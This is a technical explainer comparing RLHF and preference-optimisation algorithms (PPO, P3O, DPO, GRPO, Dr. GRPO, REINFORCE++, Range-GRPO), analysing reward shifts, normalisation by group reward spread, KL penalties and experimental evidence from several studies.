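Wu and colleagues ran their own experiments in 2023, with models that are small by current standards. They trained a policy with 6 billion parameters on Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and policies with 1 and 6 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogues (HH), using reward models with 6 billion parameters. Every 500 gradient steps, they measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the supervised model on a few hundred test prompts. These measurements show how much reward each algorithm gained for a given distance from its starting point.

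On HH, P3O achieved higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence for both model sizes. On TL;DR, P3O-V2 reached almost the same highest reward as the other methods with less divergence, and online DPO had 25 per cent more divergence than P3O-V2 at the same reward. P3O-V1 reached slightly higher rewards than V2 on TL;DR but moved further from the supervised model, so Wu and colleagues used V2 for the remaining comparisons.

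On HH prompts, GPT-4 preferred P3O's response to PPO's 57.0 per cent of the time and to the supervised model's 69.3 per cent of the time. Online DPO beat P3O in 49.5 per cent of comparisons according to the reward model, but only 45.4 per cent according to GPT-4. If GPT-4 made one comparison per pair of models for each of the 280 HH test prompts, these percentages have a standard error of about 3 points. The table describes the models in this test.

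| | P3O | Online DPO | PPO | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −0.302 | −0.298 | −0.613 | −1.195 |
| KL divergence per response | 9.83 | 12.01 | 7.02 | 0 |
| KL divergence per token | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Length in tokens | 80 | 89 | 109 | 113 |

Two choices in the experiment favoured PPO. Wu and colleagues tried five learning rates for PPO and used the best one for all the methods. They also doubled PPO's batch so that every method trained on the same number of responses, which gave PPO twice as many prompts. P3O's shorter replies probably put it at a disadvantage too, since automatic judges tend to prefer longer ones. P3O led despite all this, but Wu and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, and PPO's performance also depends on $\lambda$, the critic's training and how the pipeline normalises rewards.

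The choice of checkpoints makes the GPT-4 result harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues took the checkpoint with the highest reward from each run, and P3O's had moved further from the supervised model than PPO's. If PPO had kept gaining reward at its average rate per unit of KL divergence, it would have reached a reward of about −0.38 at P3O's divergence, closing three quarters of the reward gap. PPO may not have been able to improve further, since the checkpoint used was already its best. The measurements taken throughout training are better evidence for P3O because they compare rewards at equal divergence.

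Those measurements also depend on length, since a response's KL divergence adds up over its tokens, so short replies have less. P3O's divergence per token was twice PPO's. At PPO's length of 109 tokens, the same divergence per token would have given P3O a total of about 13, more than online DPO's.

Wu and colleagues never varied the shift, so the improvement could come from any of P3O's other differences from PPO, such as the second response to each prompt or the lack of a critic. Their online DPO results are also evidence against invariance as the explanation. Online DPO is as invariant as P3O, but it gained less reward than PPO for a given KL divergence.

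Another experiment compared P3O with and without clipping. Without clipping, P3O is the same as RLOO with two samples, except for the importance ratios. Clipping gave P3O more reward for a given divergence, especially early in training and at higher learning rates, but slightly lowered the final reward. Most of P3O's advantage over PPO therefore probably comes from the part it shares with RLOO. RLOO also beat PPO in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, although PPO did suspiciously badly there.

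### Well-tuned PPO against DPO

In other studies PPO beats a method that uses only reward differences. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared PPO with DPO and other methods on tasks from dialogue to programming and reported that PPO did best on all of them. They attribute this largely to whitened advantages, large batches and a reference policy that slowly follows the trained one. On a set of competition problems, their 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4 per cent when it could submit 10 of 1,000 attempts, compared with 16.4 per cent for the 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode. That result is weak evidence about rewards learned from comparisons, because a program can check solutions to such problems.

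Their theoretical argument concerns responses that the preference data don't cover. Suppose there are three possible responses, the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain one comparison, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$. If the trained policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

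The loss is lowest at $b=0$, whatever $a$ is. A policy that gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.1 and $y_3$ a probability of 0.9 therefore minimizes the loss, even though nobody has judged $y_3$. PPO can't learn this policy, because the KL penalty becomes infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference policy.

The example is extreme, since a language model gives every response some probability. With a reference policy that gave $y_3$ a tiny probability, PPO could still have moved towards $y_3$ if the reward model overrated it. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu, Fu and colleagues found that the reward model did overrate some responses outside the data. The KL penalty kept PPO away from them, while DPO raised the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23.

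This problem comes from training on a fixed dataset, not from using reward differences. If P3O's policy began to favour $y_3$, it would sample $y_3$ more often, and the reward model would compare $y_3$ with $y_1$. The same is true of online DPO. Offline DPO has no such correction, so results where PPO beats it don't show how PPO would compare with P3O or RLOO.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, see a deeper difference between DPO and RLHF. They argue that the two have the same objective only if the reference policy doesn't favour the losing response too strongly:

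$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference policy is 100 times as likely to write the curt reply as the polite one. With a reward gap of 1.2 and $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds for the polite reply by 11, so it still writes the curt reply nine times as often. DPO can reduce its loss here without ever making the polite reply more likely than the curt one.

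But the condition only determines whether the optimal policy agrees with the labellers, and PPO and P3O have the same optimal policy. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's expected loss is the averaged loss given above for online DPO, which is lowest at $h=\Delta$ whether or not the condition holds. The objectives do differ when each pair has a single label, because DPO, like a reward model, then has no finite optimum, whatever the reference policy.

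Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, made a more controlled comparison using rewards learned from preferences. They started both DPO and PPO from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model and used the same preference data for DPO and for PPO's reward model. The table gives the average score on 11 benchmarks, on which the starting model averaged 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
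|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points on safety came entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where DPO did unusually badly. Ivison and colleagues also noticed that models trained with PPO wrote out their reasoning more often, which may explain their better reasoning scores.

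PPO outperformed DPO here even though DPO is invariant to reward shifts and PPO isn't, so any harm the shift did to PPO was smaller than the benefit of PPO's other features, such as training on fresh responses. PPO's lead was also small compared with the effect of the data. Moving from the worst dataset to the best raised the average by 6.3 points with either algorithm.

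## Dividing by the spread of a group's rewards

P3O and RLOO remove the overall level of a prompt's scores but keep the size of the gaps between them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train a model on mathematics, removes both.

### From scores to advantages

For each prompt, the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, and a reward model or a checking program scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation $s$:

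$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},\qquad \bar r=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\bar r)^2}$$

GRPO gives every token in response $i$ the same advantage $A_i$ and applies PPO's clipping to each token's importance ratio. It adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, whereas PPO subtracts it from the reward.

The four replies to the professor that scored 1.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have a mean score of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.42, so the best reply has an advantage of +1.41, the worst −1.41 and the other two zero. Adding 10 to all four scores leaves these advantages unchanged. So does multiplying the scores by 10, because the differences from the mean and the standard deviation both grow tenfold. (Programs usually add a tiny constant to $s$ to avoid dividing by zero, so the tenfold increases don't quite cancel.) Since GRPO computes $s$ separately for each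 prompt, it cancels a different scale for each prompt as well as a different shift.

### Near ties

Suppose the policy writes two replies to each of two prompts. The reward model scores the first pair 2.0 and 0.0, and the second 0.02 and 0.00. If we read the gaps as log-odds, labellers would choose the higher-scoring reply 88 per cent of the time in the first pair and 50.5 per cent of the time in the second. The standard deviation is 1 for the first pair and 0.01 for the second, so subtracting each pair's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives both pairs advantages of +1 and −1.

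The division discards what the comparisons showed about how sure the labellers were. It also amplifies the reward model's errors. Suppose each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reward model will almost always rank the clear pair correctly, but it will rank the near tie wrongly 44 per cent of the time. Without the division, the near tie's advantages would typically be about 0.07 in size, so these mistakes would have little effect compared with the clear pair's advantages of ±1. The division makes the near tie's advantages ±1 as well, even when the ranking is wrong.

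The problem with dividing by the spread of a group's rewards is that a group of near ties influences the policy as much as a group with clear differences. The squared advantages in a group always average 1, so none can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 2.65 in a group of eight. This contradicts the warning by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, that the advantage explodes when all the scores in a group are similar.

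Small groups also change what the policy learns to maximise. With two responses, the advantage depends only on which one scored higher, and *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO's normalised reward then amounts to a pairwise preference. Suppose a plain apology always scores 1.0, while a joking one scores 1.1 in 60 per cent of attempts and 0 in the rest. The plain apology has the higher average, 1.0 against 0.66, but the joking one scores higher in 60 per cent of the pairs that contain one of each, so GRPO makes the policy joke more often. In very large groups, the standard deviation hardly varies from one sample to the next, so GRPO makes the plain apology more likely instead. Hu and colleagues prove that GRPO's advantage estimate is biased for the same reason, which is that the standard deviation depends on the same few rewards that it divides.

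### Evidence from image models

Image generators provide some evidence of how near ties affect training when the reward comes from human comparisons. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image model, with GRPO on groups of eight images per prompt. One of their reward models, HPSv2, was trained to predict people's choices between images and gave similar images nearly equal scores. Its scores kept rising during training, but at around step 160 the images became badly oversaturated. With another, UnifiedReward, whose scores varied more within each group, the images deteriorated later, drifting towards an unnaturally dark style.

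The Pref-GRPO paper attributes the problem to the division and calls the inflated differences an "illusory advantage". It derives a gradient proportional to $1/s$, which holds only if the differences from the mean stay fixed as $s$ shrinks. These differences shrink with $s$, so the advantages keep their usual size.

The proposed remedy, Pref-GRPO, replaces each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in the group that it beats. A separate model compares the images two at a time. A control experiment instead computed the win rates from UnifiedReward's scores. The table gives results on two tests of how well images match their prompts.

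| Reward for training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Win rate from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rate from the pairwise model | 69.5 | 70.5 |

Switching from scores to win rates with the same reward model added less than a point on each test, but it greatly reduced the drift toward dark outputs. Most of the total gain came from the pairwise model.

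The control doesn't remove the problem that the paper describes, because GRPO divides the win rates by their standard deviation too. If eight images have different scores, their win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, whether the scores differ by 0.001 or by 10. The advantages always range from −1.53 to +1.53, so a group of near ties still gets a full-sized update. Win rates do reduce the effect of outliers. An image that stands out from seven similar ones can have an advantage of 2.65 with raw scores, but only 1.53 with win rates. This may be why the drift decreased. Training on the same scores without dividing them by their standard deviation would have tested the paper's explanation directly.

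*GOPO* (2026) takes a similar approach with language models and uses only the ranking of the responses in a group. By step 175 it reached GRPO's final validation reward, but its responses then beat the final GRPO model's only 52 per cent of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends GOPO for reward models because their rankings are more trustworthy than their scores. It also calls GRPO highly sensitive to the reward scale, but dividing by the spread cancels any change of scale, so GRPO is sensitive only to changes in the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards in a group. Ranking removes that sensitivity but, like the division, makes near ties count as much as clear wins.

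### Dr. GRPO: leaving the division out

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes dropping the division. Its version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), uses $A_i=r_i-\bar r$, which is the leave-one-out advantage multiplied by $(G-1)/G$. The near tie's advantages become ±0.01, while the clear pair's stay at ±1.

They were concerned with checkable rewards of 1 and 0, and object that the division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy. How much extra follows from a formula in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, then

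$$s=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

and GRPO's update is $s$ times the difference between the average gradients of the correct and the incorrect answers. Without the division, the factor is $s^2$. In a group of eight, a question with one correct answer has 66 per cent of the weight of an evenly split question under GRPO, and 44 per cent under Dr. GRPO. GRPO therefore still gives a very hard question less weight than a balanced one, but the reduction is smaller.

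With rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation in a group of eight is either zero or between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it can't change the relative weight of two questions by more than a factor of about 1.5. A reward model's scores have no such limit. In the example above, the division raised the near tie's weight relative to the clear pair's by a factor of 100. Experiments with checkable rewards may therefore greatly understate the effect of the division on a reward model's scores.

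Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division of each response's loss by its length. Dividing by length reinforces each token of a correct answer more when the answer is short, and penalizes each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is long. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five of the popular open-source PPO implementations they checked.

One experiment compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training a Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with no KL penalty. With GRPO, the model's answers kept growing longer even after its reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO avoided this growth and led to much shorter wrong answers, with about the same accuracy. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by the spread of rewards and the division by answer length, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of removing either one alone. The difference in answer length probably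 comes from no longer dividing by length.

### REINFORCE++: one divisor for the whole batch

Hu and colleagues still divide by the standard deviation, but compute it over the whole batch, typically a thousand responses or more. The plain version of REINFORCE++ can use just one response per prompt. It subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, then subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. Differences between the prompts' arbitrary reward levels therefore remain in the update. A second version, "with baseline", samples several responses per prompt and subtracts each group's mean before normalising over the batch. The shift $c(x)$ then cancels, and all prompts have the same divisor.

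The table shows the advantages each method gives the two pairs if they make up the whole batch and there is no KL penalty.

| Method | Clear pair: 2.0 and 0.0 | Near tie: 0.02 and 0.00 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |
| Dr. GRPO | +1 and −1 | +0.01 and −0.01 |
| REINFORCE++ with baseline | +1.41 and −1.41 | +0.014 and −0.014 |
| Plain REINFORCE++ | +1.73 and −0.59 | −0.56 and −0.59 |

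Both versions of REINFORCE++ preserve the relative size of the two gaps. But the plain version makes both replies in the near tie less likely, only because their scores are below the batch mean.

Hu and colleagues tested plain REINFORCE++ with a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on about 700,000 comparisons. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained on 20,000 prompts. On Arena-Hard, an automated test of chat responses, plain REINFORCE++ with one response per prompt scored 46.7. GRPO scored 46.8 and RLOO 44.6, both with four responses per prompt. ReMax, which uses the score of the policy's most predictable response as its baseline, scored 45.1.

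These results aren't evidence that the division does harm, since GRPO scored higher than RLOO, which doesn't divide. They also aren't evidence that the shifts in this reward model did much damage, because the only method that left them in the update tied for first place.

GRPO's reward rose quickly in this experiment, but so did its KL divergence from the reference policy. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that GRPO was exploiting the reward model. Another possible cause is that GRPO divides the reward but not the KL penalty. If the scores in a typical group have a standard deviation of 0.2, the division makes the reward five times larger relative to the penalty, which has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by five. REINFORCE++ subtracts the penalty from the reward before normalising, so the division scales both equally.

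The version with a baseline scored highest when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to solve mathematics problems with Python, a task with checkable answers. It averaged 24.1 per cent, compared with 22.6 for GRPO and 21.9 for PPO. It also used a different KL estimator from GRPO, so the change of divisor may not explain the whole difference. Hu and colleagues cite ScaleRL, a large study by another group, which found normalisation over the batch slightly better than normalisation within each prompt.

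### Range-GRPO: weighting pairs by uncertainty

A small gap between two scores may be noise unless the scores are precise. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each response a range of plausible rewards. A language model judges the response, and a small scoring model turns the judgement into an estimated reward between 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues compare such estimates with the true rewards on labelled problems to work out how wide the range must be to contain the true reward 90 per cent of the time. They also adjust the ranges as the policy's responses change during training.

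If response $i$'s range has midpoint $m_i$ and half-width $h_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac1G\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\kappa}{h_i+h_j+\kappa}\,(m_i-m_j)$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant that sets how strongly uncertainty counts. A wide range for either response reduces the weight of the comparison between them. If all the ranges shrink to single points, every weight is 1 and the formula gives Dr. GRPO's advantage.

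Weighting each pair can change an advantage's sign. In one group of eight, one correct answer had a range of 0.48 to 1, the six other correct answers had ranges of 0.71 to 1, and the only wrong answer had a range of 0 to 0.12. The uncertain correct answer has a midpoint just below the group's mean, so Dr. GRPO gives it an advantage of −0.002. Range-GRPO with $\kappa=1$ gives it +0.003, because its only favourable comparison is with the precisely scored wrong answer. Both advantages are so close to zero that the change would hardly affect the policy. When $\kappa=1$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a weight can't fall below one half, so this setting makes only a mild correction.

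On a small synthetic task where GPT-2 had to pick the best candidate from a set, Range-GRPO averaged 39.4 per cent accuracy over three runs. Lee and colleagues also reduced each range to its midpoint, lower end or upper end, and trained on these scores with GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO was more accurate in all three cases, by 2.7 to 7.8 points. This comparison is close to a direct test of the division with noisy rewards, and the results favour leaving it out. But accuracy varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points for Dr. GRPO on midpoints.

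They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,024 mathematics problems with known answers and 1,024 general questions without them. Range-GRPO averaged 42.7 per cent on mathematics and 56.6 per cent on other subjects. TraPO, the best competing method that also had answers for only half the questions, averaged 40.6 and 52.9 per cent. They didn't run Dr. GRPO on the same midpoints in this experiment, so the results don't show how much the weighting contributed.

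Range-GRPO's judge estimates whether an answer is correct, which gives its rewards a fixed level. Each Bradley-Terry reward model instead has its own arbitrary $c(x)$. If a developer measured uncertainty by how much several of these models disagree about each score, the ranges could be wide even if the models agreed exactly about the gaps between responses. Centring each model's scores within the group first would remove this false uncertainty.

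### The case for dividing

Without the division, prompts with wider score gaps have more influence on the policy. This is reasonable only if the gaps are accurate log-odds, and a reward model may score a working program only slightly above a broken one. GRPO divides by each group's own spread, which gives that pair as much weight as any other. Batch normalisation doesn't equalise the weights because it divides all prompts by the same number.

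The division also lets developers switch to a reward model whose scores have a different spread and keep the same learning rate and KL coefficient. With Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, wider scores would act like a higher learning rate and a weaker KL penalty.

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge and Liang (2026) argue that a prompt's reward variance is related to the curvature of its objective, which limits how large a step is safe, and that dividing by the standard deviation therefore adapts the step to each prompt. They prove that, under certain conditions, GRPO converges faster with this division than without it. They tested the theory on two sets of mathematics problems. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the methods with and without normalisation were statistically indistinguishable. They attribute this to the prompts being too similar for the adaptation to help.

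Faster convergence is useful only if the reward is worth maximising. When one of eight solutions passes a check, the low standard deviation reflects a rare success that the policy should learn from. But if a reward model scores all the responses in a group almost equally, people may not care which one they get.

A developer can also leave such groups out. DAPO, a variant of GRPO for checkable rewards, skips groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. That rule would almost never apply to a reward model, because its scores are rarely exactly equal. Yao and colleagues use a threshold instead, because group normalisation can amplify a judge's noise. They sample a new group if the judge finds no material difference between the unfinished coding attempts, or if the scores cover too small a range. For the groups they keep, they subtract the mean but don't divide by the spread.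 Their judge was noisy, and its scores agreed with the final test results on only 60 to 65 per cent of pairs.

### Which changes in the reward cancel

The table below follows from each method's formulas. "Yes" means that the policy update on the same samples stays exactly the same when the reward changes. Rescaling factors are positive, $\gamma=1$, and there is no KL penalty ($\beta=0$), except in the online DPO row, where $\beta$ is a fixed positive value because the update disappears at $\beta=0$.

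| Method | Unaffected by a shift for each prompt | Unaffected by one rescaling of all rewards | Unaffected by a different rescaling for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, critic not yet adapted | No | No | No |
| PPO, converged critic | Yes | Only with whitened advantages | No |
| P3O and leave-one-out | Yes | No | No |
| Online DPO | Yes | No | No |
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dr. GRPO | Yes | No | No |

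In P3O, leave-one-out and Dr. GRPO, rescaling all rewards multiplies every update by the same factor, which an optimiser such as Adam largely cancels. In online DPO, rescaling changes the preferences that the policy learns to match.

A KL penalty doesn't change whether a shift in reward affects each method, but it does change the effect of rescaling. PPO, P3O and leave-one-out subtract the penalty from the reward, so rescaling the reward model's scores changes $r/\beta$. Whitening can't undo this, and a common rescaling then affects even PPO with a converged critic.

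GRPO's row stays the same because its penalty is outside the advantage, but the near tie then affects where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. Suppose a prompt has only two possible one-token replies, equally likely under the reference policy, and $\beta=0.1$. A policy that maximises the reward minus the usual KL penalty would choose the better reply 55 per cent of the time if the rewards differ by 0.02, and practically always if they differ by 2. GRPO with groups of two and the same penalty would multiply the odds of the better reply by $e^{1/\beta}$, about 22,000, in both cases. According to Vojnovic and Yun, GRPO's own penalty is in effect closer to the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. This restrains the policy more, but the policy would still choose the better reply 95 per cent of the time in both cases.
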